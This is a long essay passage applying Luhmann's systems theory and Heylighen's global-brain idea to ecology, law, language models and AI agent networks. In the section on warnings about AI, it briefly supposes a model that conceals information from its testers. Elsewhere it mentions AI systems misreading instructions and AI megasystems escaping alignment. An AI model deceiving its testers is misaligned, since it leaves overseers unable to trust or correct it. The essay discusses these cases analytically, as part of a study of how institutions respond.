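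For Luhmann, society consists of communications, so pollution can affect it only through communication, for example when it makes people ill and they complain. Ziemann (2011) calls an ecological problem that nobody communicates about socially non-existent. People also mostly learn of such problems from communication. Bergthaller points out that a cancer patient would never connect the illness with plasticisers without having read that researchers had linked the two.

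Talk changes little unless it fits a function system's code. The economy's code is payment or non-payment, so a dying forest matters to the economy once its owner has less timber to sell. It matters to the law once someone can show that a factory broke an emission limit. Each system then reacts to its own version of the problem. The factory's managers respond to the fine, and if it is cheaper than a filter, they pay it and the trees go on dying. Society reacts too little when no code registers the damage or when the registered version leaves out most of what matters.

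Society can also react too much, because function systems disturb one another. Luhmann's examples include a payment to a politician that is economically insignificant but becomes a political scandal, and court rulings that hardly affect other rulings but block whole areas of policy. A small event in one system can set off a large one in the next, and the outcome may be very unlike the change in nature that started it. People then see the outcome as a separate danger and demand that somebody control it.

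Luhmann criticised the environmental movement. He wrote that its members had learned to respect natural balances, yet demanded interventions in society "as if it was not a system at all". They spoke in terms of fear and moral outrage, which he considered ineffective at best. Miller and Sanderson (2020), in a conference draft, similarly argue that the moral code of environmentalism does not resonate with the function systems. The movement also claimed to speak for society as a whole, but anyone who does so speaks from inside society, as one group among others. Bergthaller notes that many opponents saw only self-righteous white urbanites.

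Looking back after thirty years, Bergthaller finds Luhmann's assessment remarkably prescient. There are now environmental laws, green party platforms, prices for some ecological costs, and products that consumers pay extra for because they are green. Many of these changes did good, but they fall far short of what the environmental movement hoped for.

That is weaker support than it seems, because almost any outcome between inaction and revolution would have fitted the forecast. The best counterexample is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, agreed only a year after the book, in which governments limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The world has since almost stopped making them. A follower of Luhmann can reply that this danger was unusually easy to translate, because scientists could measure the damage, only a few firms made the chemicals, and those firms could sell substitutes.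 The reply is plausible, but it would be stronger if it had been made before the protocol was agreed.

### Risk and danger

In a 1991 book, Luhmann distinguished risk from danger. A possible harm is a risk if people attribute it to a decision, and a danger if they attribute it to the environment. The distinction doesn't depend on how severe or probable the harm is. Getting wet was a danger before umbrellas existed, but it is now a risk because anyone who gets wet could have taken an umbrella.

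The same event can be a risk for one person and a danger for another. An engineer who builds a dam takes a risk, which she has weighed against the electricity it will produce. For the villagers below, who had no say in the decision, the dam is a danger, and they may reject it even if they accept her estimate of the chance that it will burst. Luhmann's distinction explains why better estimates often fail to end such disputes, since the two sides disagree about who may expose whom to which dangers.

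Applied to AI, the distinction puts a company that releases a powerful model in the engineer's position and most of the public in the villagers'. If ten thousand firms each hand a few decisions to software, no particular decision produces the combined effect. People are then likely to experience it like the weather, as a danger that nobody is answerable for, even though it resulted entirely from people's choices.

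### A warning about AI

Luhmann died before the present dispute about AI, but we can extend the argument of *Ecological Communication* to it. Suppose engineers at an AI company report that their newest model conceals information from its testers.

In the economy, the report matters if it delays a product, frightens customers or makes insurance more expensive, and the warning is then reflected in prices. Lawyers need a plaintiff with a loss and a rule that somebody broke. Shareholders may provide both by suing the company for keeping the report from them, but that lawsuit is about disclosure to investors and barely addresses the model. In politics, the opposition can use the warning against the government, which may lead to a vote. Scientists write a paper, and its referees ask whether the model really concealed anything or whether the test was badly designed.

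All of these people may do their jobs well. The referees are right to be strict, as is the judge to rule only on the complaint. But the engineers wanted to know whether anyone should build such a model at all, and by the end no one is considering that question.

Luhmann's theory gives no reason to expect the strength of the reaction to match the size of the danger. The reaction could be too weak if the referees are unconvinced and nobody has yet lost any money. It could also be too strong if a preliminary result sinks a share price, the fall becomes a political scandal, and the scandal produces a hasty law against the wrong kind of system.

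The theory is not a guide to action, and Bergthaller warns against reading it as a case for giving up. One practical inference is that people who want warnings about AI to have effects might do better to prepare the translations in advance than to make the warnings louder. Liability rules, for example, could make dangerous models expensive.

### Do communications produce communications?

Luhmann's theory depends on treating society as a closed system that makes its own parts, and the biologists who invented autopoiesis did not think it was one. Whitaker (1995) collects the objections in *The Observer #10*, a newsletter on their work. Varela wrote in 1981 that it was "very farfetched" to describe social interactions as the production of components. He also pointed out that animal societies have nothing like a cell's membrane. He was willing to call social systems autonomous, meaning that their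 interactions keep regenerating the network of interactions, but he reserved "autopoiesis" for systems that literally produce their components.

Maturana had two reasons for refusing, according to Becerra and Giordano (2019), in *Sistemas, sociología y constructivismo en el debate entre Maturana y Luhmann*. One was that extending the idea beyond molecules means loosening the definition. If a society seems to produce itself, that is a by-product of its members' keeping themselves alive. His other reason was that the extension misses what is social about society, which he located in the way people coordinate their behaviour with one another. (He went on to restrict the social to relations that rest on love, which would leave sociologists without much of their subject.)

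Luhmann replied that he had abstracted the general form of self-production from life and looked for it elsewhere, without claiming that society is alive. A cell has lasting elements and a boundary in space, whereas society's elements are events, and its boundary depends on whether one event connects to another as a communication. Society needs no physical boundary, since an event such as a falling rock cannot connect to others in this way. Luhmann even considered society more completely closed than any organism, because an organism has other organisms around it, but there are no communications outside society.

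Another defence, which Whitaker reports from Luhmann's translator John Bednarz, is that Varela's difficulty disappears once the components are communications and not people.

That only moves the difficulty. *Can Social Systems be Autopoietic?* (Mingers, 2002) considers whether social systems meet the original definition and, if they do not, whether a weaker version might suit them. The answer depends on what produces the components. An enzyme takes part in the reaction that makes the next molecule, but a question needs a person to hear it, think and speak before there is an answer. According to the online encyclopedia EncycloSearch, Maturana similarly objected that communications presuppose people who communicate.

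Luhmann agreed that no system has all the causes of its own production at its disposal, "unless it be God". By production he meant only that a system's network of communications determines what counts as one of its units. For example, a signature on a piece of paper is a payment only because other payments came before it and others can follow. If the banking system disappeared, the same signature would just be a written name.

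This is a good point about payments, but it describes a weaker kind of self-production than a cell's. A cell's network makes its parts and also makes them count as parts. Society's network only makes communications count as parts, and people outside it produce them. This matters for the comparison with organisms, because a cell that got its enzymes from outside would no longer produce itself. In Luhmann's society the producers are already outside, and his definitions don't require them to be human, so a language model could take part if others understood its output as utterances and replied.

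### The missing subject

Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued with Luhmann from the early 1970s on, objected that the theory had replaced the human subject with the system. In Habermas's view, people can reach an understanding by giving one another reasons, and through public debate a society can form a judgement about where it is going. Luhmann's theory leaves no place for this, because its function systems observe one another and nobody can judge society as a whole.

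Luhmann replied in part that Habermas expected too much of communication, because people can accept or reject what is communicated and communication has no built-in tendency towards acceptance. His followers also question where Habermas himself stands. Habermas divides society into systems, such as the economy, and a "lifeworld" of everyday understanding. But they argue that he knows the lifeworld mainly as a professor who publishes books, and that for most readers he is part of science.

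Luhmann also denied that placing people in society's environment belittles them. He argued that a system needs its environment as much as it needs itself, and that someone who is not a part of society has more freedom than a cell has in a body. His biological critics Maturana and Varela held a similar view, writing in 1987 that organisms allow their components the least autonomy and human societies allow theirs the most. This difference is a good reason to be wary of comparing a society with an organism.

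Habermas's objection still has some force. If nearly all payments passed between automated firms and most people had nothing to spend, the economy would still be working by Luhmann's description, because payments would continue to lead to further payments. The poverty would appear in the theory as a disturbance, and only if someone communicated it. The theory can describe how such an economy might arise and persist, but the judgement that it would be terrible needs some other basis.

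### What the theory forbids

Luhmann acknowledged that the concept of autopoiesis has "no empirical explanatory value". It identifies a kind of system, and explanations have to come from the operations and structures of particular systems. Critics think he didn't get far enough in developing such explanations. *Foundations Of Niklas Luhmann's Theory Of Social Systems* (2005) calls the biological theory a poor choice of model because it is only descriptive. *System Theory and Empirical Science* (2005) adds that systems theory is too abstract to have well-defined links with data, and that Luhmann should have moved beyond it to study concrete social systems.

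Corrupt courts show why Luhmann's claim that law produces itself is hard to test. The Brazilian legal scholar Marcelo Neves argued that where bribes, family ties and political pressure decide cases, law does not produce itself, and other systems determine the outcome. Luhmann held that closure does not come in degrees, and he distinguished self-production from its causes. On his account, a bribe can help cause a ruling, but the ruling is still an operation of the law that later rulings can cite. It is hard to imagine a court whose behaviour would refute this, or even show that closure comes in degrees.

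The claim that function systems react only in their own terms has the same weakness, because a system's programs can take anything into account. If a central bank starts to consider the climate, supporters of the theory can explain that as a change of program, and if it doesn't, they can explain that by the system's code, so the claim fits either outcome.

The argument about resonance is stronger because it can be made testable. For example, experts might consider two hazards from AI equally serious. One is bad medical advice from a chatbot, which injures particular patients who can sue. The other is a slight loss of influence for many millions of people, none of whom could name a sum they had lost or a rule that had been broken. Luhmann's argument implies that institutions will react sooner and more strongly to the medical advice. The argument would be wrong if, over many such pairs, institutions'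 reactions followed the experts' estimates and did not depend on how easily a harm could be turned into a price or a lawsuit.

An economist would make the same forecast without any theory of communication, because hardly anyone has much to gain by fighting a harm spread so thinly. The two explanations predict different outcomes when rich and determined people want something done about a harm that fits no code. If incentives explain the inaction, their money should bring results fairly soon. Luhmann would expect them to fail until somebody invents a form that fits one, such as a tradable permit or a new ground for suing.

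## Language models in a society made of communications

If society consists of communications, a chatbot that answers letters may be adding to society itself, whereas a tractor only changes society's surroundings. That depends on whether the chatbot's answers count as communications, which Luhmann left open. In 1997 he wrote that nobody had settled whether work or play with computers could count as communication, as the sociologist Elena Esposito notes in *Artificial Communication?* (2017).

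Keenan and Sokol (2023), in *Mind the Gap!*, apply Luhmann's theory to the problem of explaining automated decisions. They take the strictest view, that technology does not communicate and computers belong to the environment of communication. But Luhmann's theory puts people in that environment too, so being outside society doesn't distinguish a machine from a person. We still have to ask whether a machine can do for communication what a person does.

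### Taking part without understanding

Esposito thinks that a language model can take part in communication, at least as the speaker. Luhmann defines communication from the receiver's side. If a man waves away a fly, and a passer-by takes this for a greeting and waves back, they have communicated, whatever the man had in mind. The speaker's thoughts are not part of the communication, so a speaker without thoughts might also be able to communicate.

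A watch also gives people information they didn't have, but nobody converses with it, because double contingency is missing. In double contingency, each of two parties could act otherwise, each chooses in light of what the other may do, and both know this. A robotic toy only imitates it. The child reads feelings into the toy's reactions and so encounters its own perspective, as in a mirror.

Esposito thinks search engines go further. Google's original ranking method, PageRank, ignored a page's content and counted the links to it, giving more weight to links from pages that many others linked to. The answer to a query therefore reflects the choices of many other users. None of them had that answer in mind, and it would not exist if nobody had asked. Esposito calls this "virtual double contingency" and describes the exchange as artificial communication.

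Esposito argues that a machine becomes a participant in communication when its response is unpredictable but fits the question, and when the user can attribute the information only to the machine. The reader of a book communicates with its author, but nobody wrote the paragraph that ChatGPT produces on request. *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* (Esposito, 2025) extends the argument to models like ChatGPT.

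In 2017 she also argued that no algorithm can produce possibilities that its data do not already imply. She discussed AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly from human games and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves that astonished experts. A result from later in 2017 counts against her claim. AlphaGo Zero, a successor, learned from the rules alone by playing against itself, and won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. The rules do already imply every possible move, but that is equally true for human players.

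By 2025 Esposito was claiming that algorithms depend on people to write the training data, tune the system and supply the feedback that directs it. She concluded that fears of machines making people obsolete "appear groundless". But she did worry about faked news, and about systems that carry out instructions in ways nobody wanted, such as closing every factory to prevent workplace injuries.

Her conclusion about obsolescence doesn't follow. Much of the human writing needed to train models already exists, and developers also use models to write training texts and grade other models' answers. Besides, a machine with no understanding or wishes can still do work that people used to be paid for.

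### Are language models autopoietic?

Some theorists have described ChatGPT as a self-producing system. Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher (2025), in *From intelligence to autopoiesis*, consider this little more than a metaphor. A data centre and the neural network running in it are allopoietic, meaning not self-producing, because others build them, supply what they run on and replace their parts. Maturana and Varela gave a car factory as an example of such a system.

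Zönnchen and colleagues don't regard language models as ordinary machines either. They describe conventional software as a strict coupling, because the programmer uses a formal language to fix what it will do. If the program does something unexpected, we call it broken. A language model gets most of its structure from texts, by adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well. Those texts record the choices of countless people who could have written something else. No programmer selected the resulting patterns, and nobody can identify them just by inspecting the finished model. Zönnchen and colleagues call this a loose coupling between computation and society. It allows patterns of communication to shape a machine even if its programmers never thought of them.

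Zönnchen and colleagues argue that language models lack "re-entry". Every system in Luhmann's sense distinguishes itself from its surroundings, and re-entry happens when it applies that distinction within its own operations. A person does this when they ask whether a fear comes from the world or from their own state of mind. The immune system distinguishes the body's cells from invaders but doesn't observe itself doing so. A language model that reasons step by step may write "Is this step correct?", but according to Zönnchen and colleagues it does so because those words are a likely continuation. To achieve re-entry, it would have to observe its own text generation, recognise that it computes plausibility rather than truth, and change its processing accordingly. They doubt that any model will do this, though they don't rule it out.

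This condition is hard to test, because knowing that a sentence was a likely continuation doesn't tell us what process made it likely, and in Luhmann's theory nobody can observe another person's thoughts either. A model would have to meet the condition to be something like a mind. But Zönnchen and colleagues agree with Esposito that people's exchanges with models are already a form of communication, so a model can take part in communication long before it meets the condition.

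### Programmes inside organisations

Luhmann held that organisations consist of decisions, which they make according to decision programmes. A programme can be a rule, such as refusing a loan to anyone below a certain income, or a goal, such as reducing arrears. In *Romancing the programmes* (2026), Roth and Lien propose that language models are such programmes, embedded in the organisations that operate them.

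They arrived at this idea by having ChatGPT and Gemini discuss *Unhandled Love*, a poem written in the programming language C++, with a human passing each model's replies to the other. The poem defines an empty category called "love" and throws it as an error that nothing catches, so the program crashes. Gemini interpreted the crash as a sacrifice that lets the feeling live, while ChatGPT described only an object that the program had no instructions for handling. The models settled into the roles of romantic and formalist and argued from those positions without converging.

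The moderator then asked the two models whether they were like two stones to which a shaman lends voices, and both agreed that they were closer to the stones than to partners in communication. Their agreement is weak evidence, since they also accepted the moderator's other theoretical suggestions. The quarrel shows little about what models do when left alone, because the moderator staged it and the analysis concentrates on a poem that produced sustained disagreement.

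Roth and Lien's other example is better, and it does not depend on a language model. One organisation's credit-scoring programme can shape many other organisations' programmes, which anticipate its scores and adapt to them. Roth and Lien concede that language models are not autopoietic, but suggest that such mutual disturbances between programmes might count as communication.

On this view, whether a model is a tool or takes part in an organisation's decision-making depends on how the organisation uses its output. A bank clerk who asks a model for a draft letter and rewrites it is using a tool. If the model refuses a loan and the bank's later decisions take that refusal as given, the model has taken part in the bank's decision-making. Unlike re-entry, this is something an auditor could check from the bank's files.

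### Law without legal judgement

The legal scholar Christopher Markou has worked out what might happen if an entire institution went this way. He is criticising *The Legal Singularity* (2023), by Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie, who teach law in Toronto. They expect computers to give law a "functional completeness", in which practically every legal question has an immediate and just answer. The University of Toronto Faculty of Law summarises their forecast: law will be far more complex in detail than it is today, but fairer and much easier to know. *The Legal Singularity* offers, as a proof of concept, models that predict how American courts will apply one doctrine of tax law with over 90 per cent accuracy.

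Markou (2026) argues in *Engineered Autopoiesis* that the result would be a substitute for law. He begins with the statutes and doctrines that Luhmann calls law's programmes. Legal argument produces and revises these programmes as well as applying them.

Markou then distinguishes expectations that people correct when events disappoint them, as a forecaster does after a wrong forecast, from expectations that they keep. A theft, for example, doesn't lead anyone to repeal the law against stealing. Law maintains this second kind of expectation but can still change it through hearings, written reasons and appeals, which take time. A system that continuously updates its directives as data arrive treats norms like forecasts. Markou calls law's delays "structured friction" and regards them as the way law works, whereas Aidid and Alarie see them mainly as a drawback.

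Markou describes four changes that he thinks have already begun. Software sorts people's circumstances into categories before any lawyer sees the case. People act on predicted outcomes, so courts have fewer disputes in which to develop the law. Scores and standard forms increasingly determine which outside events the law can take into account. Detection, decision and enforcement merge into one rapid process, as when a platform finds and removes a post automatically. Officials still call things legal or illegal, but much of the judgement now lies with whoever chooses the data, sets the thresholds and defines the exceptions. He calls this "engineered autopoiesis".

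In *State v. Loomis*, for example, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The score does not bind the judge, but Markou argues that a judge who departs from it now has to explain why. The defendant can appeal against the sentence, but challenging the choice of data behind the score is much harder. Markou also argues that an appeal that runs the same model again only repeats the first assessment.

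A case from 1932 shows what could be lost. The House of Lords decided by three votes to two that May Donoghue could sue the maker of a bottle of ginger beer that she said had contained a snail. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with anybody. Three years earlier, Scottish judges had rejected similar claims about mice in ginger beer. A model trained on past cases would probably have predicted that Donoghue would lose. If she had believed the prediction and dropped her claim, the modern law of negligence would have had to wait for another claimant. A court can overturn a line of precedents with one decision, but training a model on that one extra decision may hardly change its predictions.

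Aidid and Alarie have answered earlier critics by pointing out that computed law uses the same building blocks as traditional law: established rules and facts. Markou is right that this misses his argument about how the rules get revised. The bookseller Tomlinsons' contents list for *Legal Singularity* includes a section headed "Complete, as in No Gaps – Not Complete, as in Done", so the book does not seem to envisage law that stops changing. Canadian Lawyer reports that the two professors also expect the technology to make lawyers more important.

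Their best reply concerns the people the present system fails. Alschner writes in a review that the book starts from this failure, and that access to justice remains an aspiration even in the richest legal systems. Someone who can't afford a lawyer gains little from being able to argue about doctrine for three years. Markou accepts that this harm is real, but answers that ordinary people would have even less access to the design of legal software than they have to the courts. That is plausible, but he doesn't measure either kind of access. He also admits that a defender could agree that computed law is no longer law and still prefer it.

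The phrase "no longer law" is hard to derive from Luhmann's theory. If even a bribed judge's ruling counts as law because later rulings can cite it, a ruling computed by software should count too. Markou knows that Luhmann's theory is only descriptive, and he takes his reasons for objecting from the legal theorists Angelo Golia and Gunther Teubner, who study how one part of society can override the workings of another. His case would be stronger without the dispute over what counts as law. Researchers could compare how often people with unusual cases get a rule changed before and after an agency automates its decisions.

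### From machine to machine

In the legal system Markou imagines, people are still claimants and defendants. A more alarming inference is that society might continue without any people. Society consists of communications, and these continue if two firms' models keep writing to each other.

Two steps of this inference come from Luhmann. Society's elements are communications, not people, and a communication does not contain its participants' thoughts. These steps imply that people are not parts of society, but not that society can do without them. Luhmann held that communication happens only with the help of consciousness, and Esposito writes that it "requires participants who think". In her example, information about rocks enters society only when a geologist says or writes something about them.

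The inference therefore needs a further premise, that machines can replace minds at both ends of a communication. Esposito doesn't supply it, because in her cases people ask the questions and make sense of the answers. Roth and Lien come closer when they discuss credit scores, but they offer the idea as a question for research. Luhmann expected computers to allow new forms of structural coupling, but he didn't claim that these could replace the coupling between society and minds.

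The machines also need electricity and spare parts. If people supply them, society still depends on people. Whether other machines could do so is a question of engineering and economics, not of Luhmann's theory. But followers of Luhmann can't reassure themselves that a society without people is a contradiction in terms, as someone who defines society as a group of people can.

The added premise is partly empirical, and in 2026 researchers could examine messages that machines had apparently written for one another. The messages came from Moltbook, a social network whose participants are supposed to be AI agents, programs that use language models to act on their own. For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site between 27 January and 9 March.

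Machines can evidently keep producing many messages, but these messages seldom led to further ones. In 85.6 per cent of conversations, no reply received a reply, and 91.4 per cent of those who started a thread never returned to it. On Reddit, by comparison, original posters take part in roughly 30 to 40 per cent of their own threads. A trained classifier found no argumentative connection between comment and post in 64.6 per cent of cases.

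Agents also rarely answered those who had answered them. Zerhoudi and colleagues put reciprocity at 3.3 per cent, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) puts it at 1.09 per cent, and *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which covers only the first three and a half days, at 19.7 per cent. The estimates vary too widely to give any single one much weight, but all three are below the human range.

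For Luhmann's theory, what causes the next message matters more than how long the threads are. Most Moltbook agents run on software called OpenClaw, which by default activates them every half hour. Each agent then fetches a file of instructions from Moltbook's server and follows them, looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. When the file changed at the beginning of March, the number of posts per day halved. Advice to upvote good posts had no effect until it became an explicit step in the checklist. Because a timer and an outside file kept the messages coming, largely regardless of what earlier messages had said, Moltbook was not a network of communications that produces its own next communication.

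*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reads similar material more generously. Individual agents have no lasting memory of one another, but the platform changes as they respond to, reuse and transform others' posts. This is a fair point, because Luhmann's theory also places the connections between communications, not in anyone's memory. But much of the reuse was just copying. According to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, more than a third of the messages in the first days were exact duplicates of templates. Its author could not verify that all the content came from autonomous agents rather than people or simple bots.

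Moltbook is also a poor guide to what agents could do under other conditions. Its agents had no memory between sessions, no goals of their own and nothing to gain from a reply. Agents that negotiate contracts for companies would have memory, goals and something to gain, and they would have to respond to each other's messages to agree on a price. A harder test would let such agents keep records and write their own instructions. Researchers could then stop editing those files and check a few months later whether the agents were still responding to each other's messages.

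## Heylighen's global superorganism and the global brain

Francis Heylighen counts people and machines as parts of society, whereas Luhmann counted only communications. In his account, global society consists of all living people and their roads, books and computers. It takes in ore and oil and gives off waste and heat, and he considers it alive in the same abstract sense as a cell.

Heylighen studied theoretical physics and works at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. In *Glimpsing the Global Brain* (Heylighen and Wilson, 2021), a conversation with the biologist David Sloan Wilson, he recalls that he and two colleagues were looking for a way to link texts over the internet when he came across Tim Berners-Lee's World Wide Web. Its linked pages reminded him of neurons. One colleague, the Russian émigré Valentin Turchin, had already written about a coming "super-being" made of people, and Heylighen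 concluded that the web might become its brain.

### People and things that make each other

*The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007) gives the fullest version of the argument. It starts from the fact that people produce more people with the help of artefacts such as houses and hospitals, and artefacts produce more artefacts with the help of people. Each component comes from other components of the same network, as in a cell.

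Heylighen regards global society as the only social system that is properly autopoietic, or self-producing. A car factory depends on outsiders for the parts it is made of, and countries, firms and families all import people, machines and knowledge. Global society includes everyone, so it has no other society to import from.

The global superorganism has no membrane, but Heylighen replies that the atmosphere and the Earth's crust protect it well enough, just as a hermit crab is protected by a shell it didn't make. The crab, however, also has its own skin under the shell. Heylighen also compares police, courts and armies to an immune system, which separates insiders from outsiders without a wall.

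Even global society depends on things it didn't make, such as coal and oil. Heylighen therefore allows degrees of autopoiesis, which Maturana, Varela and Luhmann refused to do. This makes the idea more realistic but weakens his claim about global society, because a large country is then partly autopoietic too, and the world differs from it only in importing less. But researchers could try to measure a degree of closure, for example by asking how much of the work of making computer chips would continue without people.

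Heylighen doesn't think a living system has to reproduce, and he points out that a childless aunt is alive. He also suggests that societies have sometimes reproduced, as when Britain's colonies became independent countries, much as vines send out shoots that later grow their own roots.

### Mines, refineries and roads

Heylighen describes how this organism works using a scheme from the systems theorist James Grier Miller, who in 1978 listed functions he thought every living system, from a cell to a society, must carry out.

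| Function | In an animal | In society |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in matter | mouth and nose | mines, quarries, oil wells |
| Converting it | digestive system, lungs | refineries, processing plants |
| Distributing it | heart and blood vessels | pipelines, ships, railways, roads |
| Producing parts | stem cells, glands | factories, builders |
| Storing reserves | fat | warehouses, silos |
| Removing waste | kidneys, lungs | sewers, dumps, chimneys |
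| Sensing | eyes, ears | reporters, researchers, satellites |
| Remembering | connections between neurons | libraries, databases |
| Deciding | higher brain functions | governments, markets, voters |

These are functions, not organs. Several parts of society can share one function, and one part can have several.

The table is weaker evidence than it looks. Anything that processes materials for long has to take them in, store some and get rid of the rest, and an oil refinery does all of this without being an organism. Miller also applied his scheme to single organs and local communities, which Heylighen does not count as organisms. As with Thomas Reid's comparison of Earth and Mars, more similarities would add little. Heylighen's account of how society regulates itself is better evidence, because it describes a mechanism.

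### How a price corrects a shortage

The American control theorist William Powers explained behaviour as a continual attempt to bring what an organism perceives closer to a goal. When a person's temperature drops, for example, shivering raises it again. Heylighen argues that a market works in a similar way without anyone in charge. Its goal is to satisfy demand, the price reflects the gap between demand and supply, and producers respond to the price.

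Suppose a city buys 100 tonnes of tomatoes a day at €2 a kilo. For each euro the price rises, buyers take 20 tonnes less a day and growers send 20 tonnes more. A frost then destroys plants that supplied 20 tonnes a day. The price rises to €2.50, so buyers take 10 tonnes less and the remaining growers send 10 tonnes more. The city now gets 90 tonnes a day.

If growers respond more strongly and send 80 tonnes more for each extra euro, the price only rises to €2.20 and the city gets 96 tonnes. In general,

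remaining shortfall = loss · *b* / (*b* + *g*),

where *b* is how much less buyers take for each extra euro and *g* is how much more growers send. The larger *g* is, the less the frost matters. Powers called this amplification, and considered it essential to good control. Nobody in the city has to know about the frost, just as no harvester ant in the nest has to know about the seeds.

In the first version of the example, half of the shortage disappeared because people stopped buying tomatoes. At €2.50 the shortage is gone, even if some of those people are hungry. Heylighen describes demand as the collective desire of all consumers, but a desire only affects the price if the consumer can pay. The market therefore balances supply with what buyers can pay for, which may be far from what people need.

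Heylighen accepts that markets fail, and he wants governments to deal with pollution and speculative bubbles. He also warns about what he calls reduced friction. Cheap transport and fast communication help markets correct themselves, but they also help epidemics, computer viruses and panics spread. He suggests that reduced friction might explain the low inflation and steady growth of the "new economy". The worst financial crisis since the 1930s began the year he published this, so his warning has held up better than his suggestion about growth and inflation.

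### More like a sponge than an ants' nest

Heylighen concedes that human society probably resembles a sponge or a slime mould more than an insect colony, because the cells of a sponge or slime mould can survive on their own. People are also ambivalent about their societies and continue to compete within them. They can change jobs, whereas most cells specialise early and irreversibly.

Slime moulds show that such ambivalence can lead to serious conflicts even within a very well-coordinated collective. In one well-known species, starving cells gather into a stalk with spores on top, and the cells in the stalk die. Some strains contribute less than their share to the stalk and more to the spores.

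Heylighen adds that he cares less about whether society is strictly a superorganism than about whether modelling it as one is useful. We can judge its usefulness by the model's predictions.

### A web that learns

Heylighen defines the global brain as the distributed intelligence that emerges from all people and machines as they interact through the internet. In 2007 he thought the web was already a memory and a set of nerves, and could learn to think.

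Heylighen based his method on a rule from neuroscience, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, that neurons which fire shortly after one another become more strongly connected. He proposed to treat web pages in the same way. The link between two pages would grow stronger if many readers went from one to the other, and links that nobody used would fade. A program could then answer a question by starting from a few relevant pages and following the strongest links outwards. When he and Johan Bollen gave their prototype the words "building", "work" and "paper", it returned "office". Heylighen believed that the network could develop a creative intelligence in this way without any sophisticated AI programs.

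### The predictions, nearly twenty years later

Unlike most writers on superorganisms, Heylighen dated his predictions and said what would count against his model. He expected most of the developments he described within 10 to 20 years, so by 2027 at the latest. He wrote that one failed prediction would be a reason to think harder, but several would be sufficient ground to abandon the model.

Heylighen predicted an automatic distribution network, ideally with conveyor belts in tunnels carrying goods from warehouses to people's basements. No large city has built one. Warehouses have become much more automated (Amazon announced in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot), but people in vans still deliver most parcels.

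Computers now have part of an immune system close to the one Heylighen had in mind. Security software learns how a computer normally behaves and can isolate it when it does something unusual. In a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, which ended in August 2025, automatic systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and repaired 43 of them. But competing companies sell these defences to whoever can pay, whereas an animal's immune system protects the whole body.

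Heylighen's best prediction was a web that learns associations from its users. Recommendation systems now do this, and language models have learned far more from the web's texts than his prototype could. But it came about differently from how he expected, because a few companies built sophisticated AI programs in their own data centres and control what these programs learned.

The global consensus on values has not appeared. In January 2025 the United States announced that it would leave the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, one of the bodies whose growing importance Heylighen had cited. The World Values Survey, which has questioned people in dozens of countries since the 1980s, shows rich Western countries moving further from the rest on tolerance and self-expression. Heylighen could answer that everyone still values health, friendship and honesty, but that was equally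 true before the internet.

Heylighen predicted that corporations and governments would find it harder to control society for their own purposes, but the evidence for a decline of hierarchy is mixed. Some large firms have cut layers of management, and in 2025 Google said it had removed more than a third of the managers who led small teams. But executives ordered the cuts, and having fewer middle managers may give them more power.

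He also predicted more freedom. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, reported in 2025 that global freedom had declined for the nineteenth year in a row. The decline began in 2006, the year before he published. Heylighen defined freedom more broadly, to include travel and choice of career, and many people have gained more of both, but he also explicitly included freedom of expression.

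By his own rule, this puts the model in serious doubt. The failed prediction about freedom is the most instructive because he had derived it from a principle of control theory, the cybernetician Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety. Under this law, a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances to deal with. No central office can match the variety of a whole society, so Heylighen concluded that an efficient superorganism would leave most decisions to its members. This reasoning holds as long as supervision is expensive. If software can read every message and watch every camera, a government or an employer can supervise much more closely than Heylighen assumed, and leaving people free is no longer so clearly the efficient choice.

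### Why the global brain was supposed to be benevolent

According to the P2P Foundation Wiki's *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, Heylighen expected superintelligence to be spread across all people and artefacts rather than contained in a single machine. He foresaw a practical version of omniscience, omnipotence and "omnibenevolence", though he admitted many dangers on the way.

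Lenartowicz (2017), in *Creatures of the semiosphere*, explains why the global-brain school expects people to benefit. In its view, people are already here and decide which new technologies to use and improve. Only technologies that serve them survive, so the global brain will consist of people and the machines that have proved best for them.

Marta Lenartowicz, who herself worked at the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, objects that social systems in Luhmann's sense, such as organisations and states, do the selecting along with people. She argues that these systems may already be the most advanced intelligence on Earth, which makes them a third party besides humans and technology. In the abstract of an earlier talk, *Niklas Luhmann's Social Systems*, she calls people merely "environmental resources" for such systems.

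Lenartowicz had argued, with Weinbaum and Braathen (2016) in *Social systems*, that organisations are literally cognitive agents. The paper begins with the astronaut Alan Shepard, who said "A-OK full go" as NASA launched him into space in 1961. Shepard chose what to report and how to say it, but not how others would understand it, and the phrase became an American idiom for things going smoothly. Every such communication limits what can sensibly follow. Lenartowicz and colleagues argue that, over many years, NASA's communications formed a sequence that has its own identity, adapts to its surroundings and is not under any employee's control.

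This could affect technology too. For example, a hospital's nurses might prefer software that is quick to use, and its patients might prefer software that leaves the nurses more time. The hospital buys the program that produces the records its insurers demand, and its maker earns the money to develop it further. Everyone involved has a sensible reason, but the nurses' and patients' wishes have little influence on which program survives.

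The example supports Lenartowicz's conclusion but doesn't require the hospital to think. One communication limits the next, but the same is true of moves in a chess game, which has no interests. To show that an organisation has its own interests, one would have to find a state that it keeps restoring even though its members want something else. Even without minds, organisations weaken the optimistic argument, because they pay for much of the technology and choose it by criteria that differ from people's wellbeing.

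The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) accepts much of Heylighen's description but draws a more pessimistic conclusion. She argues that many people are becoming nodes in a global brain network, and warns that AI services from separate companies may organise themselves into opaque "megasystems" that escape the usual alignment methods. She describes these systems as weakly emergent, so her warning doesn't depend on there being a global mind either.

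### One society without rivals

Even if global society regulates itself, we need a reason to expect it to do so for anyone's good. For ant colonies, that reason is selection among many rival colonies. There is only one global society, so there are no others to compare it with, and Twyman and Gardner's covariance is zero.

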